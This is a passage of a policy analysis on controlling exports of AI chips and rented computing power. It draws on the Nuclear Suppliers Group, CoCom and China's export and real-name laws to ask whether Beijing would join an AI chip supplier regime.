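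Small rentals are the harder problem because lowering the threshold to one chip would multiply the checks and probably make each one less thorough. A lower threshold also wouldn't stop criminals who break into other people's cloud accounts to use the chips those customers rent. The 2024 proposal covered only services on which customers can run software they choose, so somebody who just sends questions to a company's model would not have had to identify themselves.

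Besides checking identities, banks monitor accounts and report suspicious activity, which is a more direct way to single out dangerous customers of any nationality. The Commerce Department proposed something similar in 2024, when it offered to exempt providers from the identity rules if they ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. But a company that rents out bare chips sees much less than one that hosts a model, because the customer runs its own software and may encrypt its data. The company can observe how heavily the chips are used and how much data moves between them, which may distinguish training from other uses but won't reveal whether the customer is using a model to plan a cyberattack.

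### Privacy and China's real-name rules

If cloud companies had to identify every customer, they would hold passports, addresses and ownership records for millions of harmless people. Hackers can steal these files and governments can demand them. Journalists and political exiles have good reasons to rent a server without giving their names. A threshold like Egan and Heim's would exempt most of these people, but it would also exempt nearly every small group that the second purpose is about. I see no threshold that would exempt the student and still catch the front company, since the front company wants only twice as many chips as the student.

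China has required companies to check customers' identities for years. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing internet access, phone lines, messaging and some other services. The 2022 law against telecoms and online fraud explicitly extends this duty to cloud services and server hosting. China also uses identity checks to counter terrorism. Its counter-terrorism law, in force since 2016, requires internet and telecoms companies, among others, to refuse customers whose identity is unclear or who won't submit to a check.

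China's own law already requires the kind of identification that a neutral duty to identify cloud customers would add, so Beijing would find it awkward to object to such a duty in principle. Its complaint about the November 2026 rule was about whom the rule restricts. VOA quotes a foreign ministry spokesman accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of interfering in China's trade with other countries.

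A Western critic of identity checks would see the Chinese rules as more of a warning than a reassurance. The police can use the same records to find a fraudster or someone who has criticised the government. Since July 2025 China has offered a voluntary state-run digital identity, which lets people prove who they are without giving their details to each website. This reduces the data that private companies hold, but it makes it easier for the state to follow a person from one service to another.

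### Who gets the records

Records collected for a neutral purpose could later be used to target China. To find out whether a sanctioned group owns a customer, a provider has to trace the customer's owners, which also shows whether any of them are Chinese. BIS could use the same records to enforce section 744.24. This is more than a theoretical worry with the American proposals, because the 2021 order combined a duty to identify all foreign customers with a power to cut off a whole country.

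A government's promise to use the records only against terrorists and criminals is weak protection, since a later government can change the rule and the records will still be there. A safer option would be for the provider to keep the records and tell the authorities only when a name matches an agreed list. The provider could also delete the ownership details after the check, but investigators would then lose the trail that makes the check useful after an attack.

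Section 744.24 requires suppliers to obtain information about a data centre's checks and be ready to give it to BIS. A Chinese company that rents computing power in a third state must therefore assume that what it tells its provider can reach the US government, which gives even an honest company a reason to conceal its ownership. Under a purely neutral duty, it would lose nothing by disclosing its ownership.

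The January 2026 rule on H200 sales already contains a customer check that doesn't refuse customers just for being Chinese. But applicants must also list remote users from certain countries, so the check still produces a record organised by nationality, even though it is fairly neutral about who gets access.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese cloud company could therefore identify every customer, check the names against a shared list of terrorist groups and still be unable to show an American official that it had done so. If a North Korean front company tried to rent chips in Shenzhen, the United States would have to rely on the Chinese government's assurance that the provider had refused.

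## How could Moscow help to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group while under a Western embargo?

Moscow could help to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) because the group and the Western embargo were aimed at different buyers. The NSG's founders agreed on terms for selling nuclear goods to countries without nuclear weapons. CoCom, the Western committee that ran the embargo, kept strategic goods, including nuclear ones, from the communist states. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and its own nuclear industry, so CoCom's nuclear embargo did it little harm, and the NSG put no limits on what Moscow could buy.

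China is in a weaker position on AI chips than Moscow was on nuclear technology, because Chinese companies still want American chips and Washington still wants to limit how many they get. Russia's position since 2022 has been between the two. It remains an NSG member, although the United States refuses to sell it some of the goods that the group controls.

### From India's test to the London meetings

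India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and described the explosion as peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

American officials were already uneasy about such sales. Eight weeks before the test, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974) proposed talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing. An enrichment plant concentrates the kind of uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and a reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

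One group of suppliers, the Zangger Committee, already had a list of goods that its members would sell only under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. But the committee worked under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France had refused to sign. A buyer that disliked the committee's terms might have got easier ones from France.

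Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose to hold a small, discreet meeting of the leading nuclear suppliers rather than a large public conference. He told his staff that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so other governments ought to share the work. The State Department began its approach to Moscow in October 1974, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

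The seven founders were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They first met in London in April 1975 and agreed on their guidelines that November. All except the Soviet Union belonged to CoCom, so they were also helping to enforce an embargo on Moscow.

Kissinger's advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part, though it was not yet a major nuclear exporter. They were less sure how it would feel about being the only communist state among American allies, so they presented the seven founding members as the nucleus of a larger group that could include Soviet allies. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976, along with Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

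### What Moscow wanted

The Soviet Union had clear reasons to join, although American officials wrote far more about how to win over France than about what Moscow wanted. It had helped China build a nuclear industry in the 1950s, and the two governments had fallen out before China tested its first bomb in 1964. Moscow also wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology. In a suppliers' group, Soviet diplomats could press for limits on what West German companies sold.

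Moscow seems to have been a willing member. It had agreed to attend by December 1974, while France was still undecided. Although it was on good terms with India, it insisted on safeguards when it sold India heavy water later in the decade. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, found in British archives that the Soviet Union was among the members that wanted to continue NSG meetings when France opposed them in 1977.

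Washington was also thinking about non-state actors. A State Department paper of July 1974 warned that "even subnational groups" might one day threaten the United States with nuclear violence. The guidelines dealt with that danger mainly by requiring buyers to guard nuclear material against theft.

### What the guidelines required

The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978 at the request of fifteen governments, four of them in the Soviet bloc. They applied to exports to any state without nuclear weapons:

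- **No explosions.** The buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, including a "peaceful" one.
- **Safeguards.** Suppliers would sell goods on an agreed "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards. The list included plutonium, reactors, heavy water, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing.
- **Physical protection.** The buyer had to guard nuclear material and sites.
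- **Restraint.** Suppliers would be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer could not use a supplied plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.
- **Resale.** The buyer had to obtain similar promises before passing the goods on.

The guidelines were not a treaty, and the group had no way to punish a member that ignored them.

The founders disagreed most about how much safeguards should cover. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer would have to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. France would accept inspections only of the goods supplied and what they produced, because it thought anything more would impose the Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations on countries that had not signed it. France prevailed because Kissinger had promised the French in April 1975 that the group would decide by consensus. The group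 did not adopt full-scope safeguards until 1992, after France had decided to join the treaty.

Kissinger had offered the consensus rule to reassure Paris, but it also gave Moscow a veto. French officials had told their partners they did not want a CoCom-like regime for nuclear technology. So some of the features that made the group easy for Moscow to accept were included to satisfy a Western ally.

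The guidelines covered only sales to countries without nuclear weapons, so the four founders that had them were exempt as buyers. One of Britain's stated aims for the talks was to leave its status as a nuclear-weapon state unaffected, and Stewart thinks the other nuclear powers probably wanted the same. The guidelines did cover sales to the other three founders, Canada, Japan and West Germany, because they had no nuclear weapons.

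### CoCom's atomic list

The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949. Its members, seventeen by 1990, jointly decided which goods to embargo and to which countries. They too worked by consensus, so any member could block an exception for a sale to Moscow. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, describes three CoCom lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The industrial list consisted mostly of dual-use items, which have civilian and military applications.

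CoCom's embargo was aimed at rivals, but it treated some more leniently than others. In 1985 CoCom accepted an American proposal to let members sell more advanced goods to China than to the Soviet Union without a joint review.

CoCom's atomic energy list covered items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, and the NSG's trigger list covered much the same kind of goods. Export rules in British-ruled Hong Kong included an atomic energy list, probably copied from CoCom's, that named plutonium, thorium and heavy water. The NSG's list also named plutonium and heavy water.

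So the two lists did overlap, at least in part. The National Academies study explains the difference between them by destination. The trigger list was for sales to the nuclear "have-nots" and to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas CoCom's list was for sales to its own targets, many of which had signed the treaty. Heavy water shows how the two sets of rules would have worked around 1980:

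| Seller and buyer | CoCom | NSG guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to the Soviet Union | Embargo, unless all members agreed to an exception | Did not apply, because the buyer had nuclear weapons |
| Britain to Argentina | No embargo | Promises and safeguards required |
| Soviet Union to Argentina | Did not apply, because the seller was not a member | Promises and safeguards required |
| Britain to Poland | Embargo, unless all members agreed to an exception | Promises and safeguards required |

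Poland came under both sets of rules because it was a communist state without nuclear weapons, but it still joined the NSG in 1976. A Polish official could therefore help set the group's conditions for selling nuclear goods to Argentina while Poland had trouble buying the same goods from Britain.

The two systems remained separate even after the Cold War. *Pages 5-8 from FCO 177-1357* (2023), an archive's summary of a British memo about CoCom's successor, describes a State Department list of highly sensitive goods, including nuclear items, that should not go to Russia. The memo's author asked whether this duplicated existing work on non-proliferation. Russia had long been a member of the NSG by then, but the State Department evidently did not think membership entitled it to buy everything the group controlled.

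### Why the nuclear embargo cost Moscow little

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the year CoCom began. In 1954 it opened a small nuclear power station near Moscow. By the early 1970s it was selling enrichment services to western Europe, so some CoCom members were buying from the nuclear industry they were trying to hold back.

*East-West Strategic Trade Controls* (1958), an internal memo of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reviews the nuclear items then under CoCom embargo. The commission's staff doubted that an embargo on items such as radiation detectors would work, partly because of what the Soviet bloc could already supply for itself. But they wanted to keep the embargo on several other items that Britain had proposed to drop, because those were important for making bomb material. The Soviet nuclear industry grew a great deal in the seventeen years between the memo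 and the London meetings.

The accounts by Stewart and the National Security Archive contain no sign that Moscow demanded an end to the nuclear embargo as a condition of joining. It might have done so if it had needed Western reactors or enrichment plants.

### Where the rivalry got in the way

Stewart concludes that Cold War politics did not seriously hold up the group's work. That may be true of the meetings themselves, but the rivalry kept some business out of them. The United States hesitated to invite Brazil, partly because it did not want to expose its nuclear talks with Brazil to the Soviet Union.

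Pakistan was a more serious case. In the late 1970s British officials found that it was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary industrial uses, for the centrifuges in which it planned to enrich uranium. Britain controlled its own exports and asked other Western suppliers to do the same, but did not approach the Soviet Union because officials feared that Moscow might exploit the matter politically and that Pakistan might move closer to the Soviets. The rivalry was only part of the reason for the slow response, since the full group had by then stopped meeting and France preferred informal contacts.

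The inverters were dual-use goods, which the NSG did not yet control. CoCom's industrial list did cover many dual-use goods, because they could strengthen the Soviet armed forces. In the early 1980s, for example, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg illegally supplied a Soviet shipyard with precision milling equipment. American officials said the equipment helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

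When the Cold War ended, the Western allies relaxed their controls on dual-use goods. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tug of war over high-tech exports* (1991), the goods they released included some that Iraq needed for its nuclear weapons programme. The embargo was aimed at the Soviet Union but had apparently also helped keep goods from Iraq, and nobody had prepared a replacement.

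The NSG began to fill the gap when it met in March 1991 for the first time in more than thirteen years. Its members agreed on a separate dual-use list in 1992. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Material, and Related Technology* states its aim as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The British defence ministry worried that members might apply the new rules to nuclear-weapon states too, which could have made it harder to buy parts for Britain's own bombs.

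If Washington relaxed its chip controls on China, it could run into the same problem, because rules that mention only D:5 may now be keeping chips from third states that Washington would still want to restrict, as CoCom's controls did with Iraq.

### Collusion between rivals

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the rival superpowers cooperated because both had learned from experience how much trouble new nuclear powers caused inside their alliances. China's bomb, for example, strengthened a government that had broken with Moscow, and France's made it easier for Paris to act independently of Washington.

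Neither superpower could easily stop the spread of nuclear weapons alone. If Washington threatens to cut off aid to a country that wants the bomb, the threat fails if Moscow offers to replace the aid. The threat works much better if Moscow also refuses to help, and Moscow has a reason to refuse if it expects Washington to refuse help to countries on the Soviet side that want the bomb. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion and compare it to a cartel.

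Coercing every country would still take too many resources. Coe and Vaynman argue that most countries had to comply voluntarily, in return for benefits such as access to civilian nuclear technology, so that the superpowers could concentrate on the few that refused. They support this theory with the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

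The main objection is that Washington may have done most of this without Moscow. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States. Coe replied in a roundtable on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF that Miller "neglects" the Soviet role.

The NSG's early history gives some support to both. Washington approached Moscow near the start, and Moscow accepted quickly, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. But several of the sales that most worried Washington in the 1970s came from its own allies. Washington did not need Soviet help to pressure France into cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan.

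Cooperation also weakened when one side had a more urgent goal. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then resumed it on a large scale, including arms, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops.

Collusion is also hard to distinguish from two governments separately pursuing their own interests. The distinction may not matter much for a chip regime, because in either case Moscow and Washington wanted to keep nuclear weapons from most of the same countries, and each accepted that the other already had them.

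### Russia since 2022

The NSG now has 48 members, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. They include Russia and Ukraine. Russia remains in the group even though its troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Since members decide by consensus, either country can block a decision, and the others could hardly expel Russia without its agreement.

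American restrictions on Russia have meanwhile become much tighter. Since the 2022 invasion, BIS has normally refused export licences for Russia, including those for nuclear equipment and machine tools. Some of these machine tools are on the NSG's dual-use list. An American company therefore can't normally sell a listed tool to a Russian factory, although Russia helps set the terms on which other countries may buy one.

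Russia's nuclear industry has been hard to punish, and the United States has depended more than Russia on their trade in enriched uranium. In 2023 Russia supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American power companies used. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium starting in August 2024, but allowed waivers until the end of 2027 because the companies could not replace it at once. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, but not on Rosatom itself.

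The shared interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. That September its foreign minister called North Korean denuclearisation a "closed issue". Russia has not left the NSG, but a supplier regime is less useful when a member protects one of the states it was meant to restrain.

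The need for consensus has also caused trouble in the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which Russia belongs. After 2022, Western governments found it increasingly hard to win agreement on new controls there. In September 2024 the United States and several partners began to coordinate controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. When a regime gives a rival a veto, the other members may end up doing their most important work elsewhere.

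### How chips compare

| | Soviet Union in the 1970s | Russia since 2022 | China and AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same goods matter for both aims? | Partly, on separate lists | Yes, including some machine tools | Yes |
| Does it need the rival's supply? | Hardly at all for nuclear goods | Little for nuclear fuel, more for machine tools | Yes, for the best chips |
| Is there an agreed class of permitted holders? | Yes, the nuclear-weapon states | Yes, for nuclear weapons | No |
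| Would the goods strengthen its armed forces? | Nuclear goods, little | Machine tools, yes | Washington thinks so |

The number of lists matters least. Heavy water was in effect on both the embargo list and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, and Western governments applied different rules to different buyers. The United States could likewise keep one rule for exporting H100s to China and another for Iran.

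China's dependence on American chips matters more. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, but Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter suggests that they do not meet demand. Beijing has also held American chips at the border, so it may be willing to accept some shortage to build up its own industry. If that industry catches up, American controls will hurt China less and its position will become more like Moscow's in 1975.

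The NSG also had a clear line between states permitted to hold nuclear weapons and everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France objected to the treaty but met this criterion because it had exploded a device in 1960. No comparable event separates countries that may have large numbers of AI chips from those that may not, and Washington does not accept that China should be allowed them.

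Such a line would also offend the countries it excluded. Developing countries suspected the NSG of being a secret cartel, which was one reason its members published the guidelines. Qi Haotian, a contributor to the same collection as Chan, already warns against "broad limitations on capability diffusion" in AI. Most countries had no use for a reprocessing plant in 1975, but almost every country now has companies that want computing power.

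The largest difference is how much the goods would strengthen the rival. By 1975 the Soviet Union had well over 10,000 nuclear warheads, and a Western reactor or a shipment of heavy water would have added very little to its strength. Washington could therefore treat it as a partner in restricting others. But BIS believes that more AI chips would help China to modernise its armed forces, which is why even the H200 exception limits how many China may buy.

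An AI chip is more like the milling machines that reached the Soviet shipyard than like a reactor, because it has many civilian uses and could also improve a rival's forces. During the Cold War, Moscow and Washington never agreed on joint controls for such goods. The NSG agreed on them only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, when Russia and the West expected to have good relations.

Russia's membership since 2022 is therefore the closer precedent for chips. It suggests that a state will stay in a supplier regime while another member denies it some of the goods the regime controls, at least when membership demands little of it and gives it a veto. It is weaker evidence that a state would join while being denied those goods, because Russia accepted the dual-use list thirty years before the present sanctions.

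## Would Beijing join an AI supplier regime while US controls on it remain?

Beijing probably would not join a supplier regime for AI chips while Washington keeps its controls on China. China has accepted such regimes while under American technology restrictions before, but it usually got trade or technology in return, and American officials now say the chip controls are not negotiable. As a member, China would also have to help monitor the third states where its companies rent the chips they can't buy.

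A narrower agreement about terrorists and criminals seems more plausible. China's export law already covers sales to terrorists, and since 2023 Beijing has called for governments to work together to keep terrorists from misusing AI.

### China's record

| Regime | Goods | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | Nuclear | Member since 1997 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear, including dual-use goods | Member since 2004 |
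| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Applied in 2004, but members did not admit it |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Outside |

China took its first steps towards these regimes in exchange for American concessions. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan, and held up sales of satellites and fast computers to China. It lifted the sanctions in 1992, after Beijing promised to observe the missile regime's guidelines. It imposed sanctions again in 1993 over the same trade, then agreed in 1994 to lift them in return for a firmer promise.

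The nuclear bargain took longer. The United States and China signed a civil nuclear trade agreement in 1985, but Washington did not put it into effect until 1998, after China had joined the Zangger Committee and promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran.

China joined a supplier regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in May 2004 while under American technology restrictions. The United States had banned arms sales to China since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and required licences to export many goods with military uses there.

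China gave up little by joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Like Moscow, it was exempt from the guidelines as a buyer and had a veto. It also kept selling reactors to Pakistan, its best customer, although the guidelines forbid such sales because Pakistan doesn't open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. China had signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma a few weeks before it joined, and the other members let that sale go ahead. It later supplied two more reactors there, claiming that an older agreement covered them. The United States disagreed but could not stop the sales. In 2016 China used the consensus rule to keep India out of the group.

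China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group is still a weak precedent for AI chips, because Washington was opening up nuclear trade with China at the time. In 2006 the US company Westinghouse won a contract to build four reactors there. The equivalent would be China joining a chip regime while its companies were gaining access to Nvidia's best products. China did stay in the group after Washington tightened its nuclear controls on the country in 2018 and put one of its main nuclear companies on the Entity List the next year. Russia has also stayed since 2022.

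China's attempt to join the missile regime failed because other members, above all the United States, believed that Chinese companies were still selling missile technology to countries such as Iran. Admission requires consensus, so one government's doubts were enough to block it. Even if Beijing applied to join an AI chip regime, Washington might likewise refuse to admit China because smugglers are still sending American chips there.

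China has its own controls on many of the chemicals on the Australia Group's list, but it has long objected to the group itself. In Beijing's view, countries that have signed the Chemical Weapons Convention shouldn't face extra restrictions from a self-appointed club of suppliers.

### One export law for both purposes

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, includes an end-use control much like the American ones. An exporter needs a licence for any goods, technology or services, even those on no control list, if it knows or should know that they may be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. If Huawei knew that a buyer of its AI chips was acting for a terrorist group, it would already need the government's permission to sell.

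The law also lets the government ban exports of controlled goods to particular countries, organisations or people, so Beijing could restrict AI chip sales to North Korea without new legislation. In 2015 Beijing began requiring licences to export some high-performance computers, citing national security.

But the same law allows Beijing to retaliate against any country that abuses export controls to harm China. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as a response to American chip controls. China's complaint that Washington uses security rules against a rival would therefore apply to some of China's own rules. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the Commerce Ministry described Chinese laws as defensive and aimed at no particular country, but the minerals ban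 named the United States.

Beijing also keeps adding controls that apply worldwide. At the end of November 2026 it imposed them on some advanced robots and their components, again citing national security. It evidently has no objection in principle to licensing sales of advanced civilian technology, and it already has officials who handle the licensing.

### The vote on peaceful uses

In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution sponsored by China on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The text supported non-proliferation but stated that developing countries still faced undue restrictions on buying materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. It passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and most other members of the supplier regimes voted against it.

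China had by then been in the NSG for seventeen years, so it clearly thinks it can belong to one supplier regime and still criticise the others. Joining an AI chip regime would be more awkward for Beijing, because many of the governments that supported China's resolution want data centres, and Beijing would be helping to decide which of them could get the chips.

### What Beijing says about AI

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. It calls on governments to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal organisations. It also opposes forming "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain.

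China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a technical document drawn up under the country's internet regulator. Similarly, its version 2.0, from September 2025, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and also treats foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a risk to AI.

A ban on selling chips to al-Qaeda would fit both halves of this position, but a limit on how many chips Malaysia may buy would fit neither unless Malaysia agreed to it. Controls on Iran or North Korea are harder to classify, because Beijing could call them either non-proliferation or obstruction of another country's development.

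Qi Haotian, who responds to Chan in the same collection, sets three conditions for cooperation with the United States. Cooperation should address specific dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons, rather than wait for agreement on political values. It should proceed in small steps, so that each side can test the other without much risk. It should also leave room for development, especially in poorer countries, and Qi writes that it should contribute to "global capacity-building, not technological exclusion".

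Qi is a scholar writing for an unofficial dialogue, so these conditions do not bind Beijing. But they are close enough to the official statements to suggest what a Chinese negotiator would ask for. A supplier regime could meet the first two conditions by covering only a few dangerous buyers. To meet the third, its members would probably have to promise chips or technical help to states that followed the rules, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to civilian nuclear technology.

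Chan's own proposals avoid the problem. He suggests common safety rules for models, information sharing about people who try to misuse them, and emergency communication channels. He notes that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the United States and China, but doesn't propose that the two countries jointly decide who else may have one.

### Autumn 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. According to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The Greek trade publication InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify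 using the channel or what information they would share.

The leaders also agreed that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. This ordinary non-proliferation agreement shows that Beijing will still join Washington in saying that a state friendly to China should be denied something dangerous. The White House did not connect the agreement to AI or chips.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

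Six days later BIS issued its rule on rented computing power. Bessent had pushed for such action for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, and was also due to discuss AI safety with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen. So the official in charge of AI cooperation was also a main sponsor of the new restrictions. Bessent may see no conflict between the two, but He Lifeng could hardly treat them as the work of separate parts of the American government.

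The Chinese Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by accusing Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed and threatening countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Like the foreign ministry, it also objected to American interference in China's trade with other countries. A supplier regime would interfere in such trade too, though Beijing would have agreed to it.

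Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. He also praised joint work against drugs and online fraud. The official Chinese account does not mention chips or the use of AI by terrorists.

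The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It also quotes Trump declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, so his position is unclear. Either way, Washington has not publicly invited China to join a chip regime.

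China's first decision after the summit was conciliatory. Its suspension of the ban on mineral exports was due to expire on 27 November, and it could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting the suspension lapse. On 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. This was a real but limited concession. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, by an American government estimate, but exporters still need licences and China still bans sales to American military users, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

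Relations soon worsened again. Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry repeated its attack on the remote-access rule.

The announced agenda for AI safety covered testing, human control and incidents. Chips came up as a dispute between the United States and China, and neither government announced an agenda that included keeping them from third states or non-state actors. The incident channel could carry a warning about a terrorist group, but neither side has said that it will. By early December, neither seemed to have published any results from a formal session of the dialogue.

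### Choosing whom to refuse

Members of a supplier regime need to agree on who should not get the goods. Washington and Beijing would agree more easily on non-state groups than on states, though even the groups would cause disagreement.

The embargo draft discussed earlier names Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. China has had friendly relations with all six and would be especially unlikely to embargo Russia, whose president, Vladimir Putin, was also in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi's lunch with Trump kept Putin waiting for a planned meeting of all three.

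North Korea is the country on the list that China would most plausibly agree to restrict, because China has voted for several rounds of UN sanctions against it. But the last of those votes was in 2017, and in 2024 China abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. Agreement on Iran would be harder, because China rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. China's agreement with Trump on Iranian nuclear weapons therefore doesn't mean it would refuse Iran ordinary computing equipment.

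Beijing might also want the regime to list groups or countries that Washington would leave out. China regards the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a serious terrorist threat. The UN still lists it, but the United States removed it from one of its own terrorist lists in 2020, saying there was no credible evidence that it still existed. Syria could cause a similar dispute. Washington has eased its controls on the country, while China abstained in November 2025 when the UN Security Council lifted sanctions on Syria's president, partly because it worried about foreign fighters.

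These disagreements give Beijing a reason to want a say in the rules. American officials alone now decide which groups count as terrorists for sales of American chips. In a regime that worked by consensus, China could ask other members to include the groups that threaten it.

### What Beijing would gain and lose

Beijing's most obvious gain from joining would be a lower risk of attack. Chan and Zheng both argue that China and the United States face many of the same dangers from hackers and terrorists. China has banks, power grids and hospitals to protect, and neither government could easily contain an engineered disease that started in a third country.

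But a chip regime would not reduce this risk very much, because chip limits are far more effective against states than against small groups. Beijing would therefore gain the most security from controls on hostile states, but it would be least willing to accept them because the states Washington has in mind are mostly friendly with China.

China might value the status of a founding member more. Founding members write the rules, and if the regime decided by consensus, China could block new limits on itself. It could also ask the other members to recognise it as entitled to large numbers of AI chips.

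However, Chinese chipmakers would lose some customers if Beijing joined, and China would lose some goodwill among developing countries. China presents itself as the power that shares technology while the United States withholds it. The November rule makes this easy to argue in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It would be harder to argue if China joined Washington in a supplier regime, even one with a much shorter list of forbidden buyers.

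Joining would also lend legitimacy to controls that Beijing condemns. China would be accepting that general-purpose chips can be dangerous enough to restrict, and American officials would cite that whenever Beijing complained about US controls on China. Careful drafting could limit the concession to named terrorists, but probably couldn't remove it.

For Beijing, the most concrete drawback of joining is that a supplier regime would monitor the third-country trade through which Chinese companies get advanced computing power. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the forecast is roughly right, more than a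 third of that computing power would depend on this trade.

The records that expose an Iranian front company also show which data centres serve Chinese companies, so Beijing would be helping to build a system that Washington could use to cut off China's supply.

### Leaving the work to Washington

Beijing can get much of a supplier regime's protection without joining. While American companies make most of the advanced chips sold around the world, American rules already keep many of them from Iran, North Korea and sanctioned terrorist groups. If those rules prevent an attack on China, China benefits, even though the United States pays for the inspectors, Nvidia loses the sales, and governments that resent the controls blame Washington.

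This is a free-rider problem. Each government would like dangerous buyers to go without chips but would prefer that another government bear the cost of refusing them. The temptation to keep selling is strongest when a country's own sales are so small that stopping them would achieve little.

To keep AI chips from small buyers, a supplier regime would need China's cooperation long before China became a major exporter. Suppose that Chinese companies export 20,000 AI chips a year and everyone else exports 2 million. A regime without China would cover 99 per cent of the trade, but a state that wants 5,000 chips for a weapons programme could still get them all from China, and would need only a quarter of China's exports.

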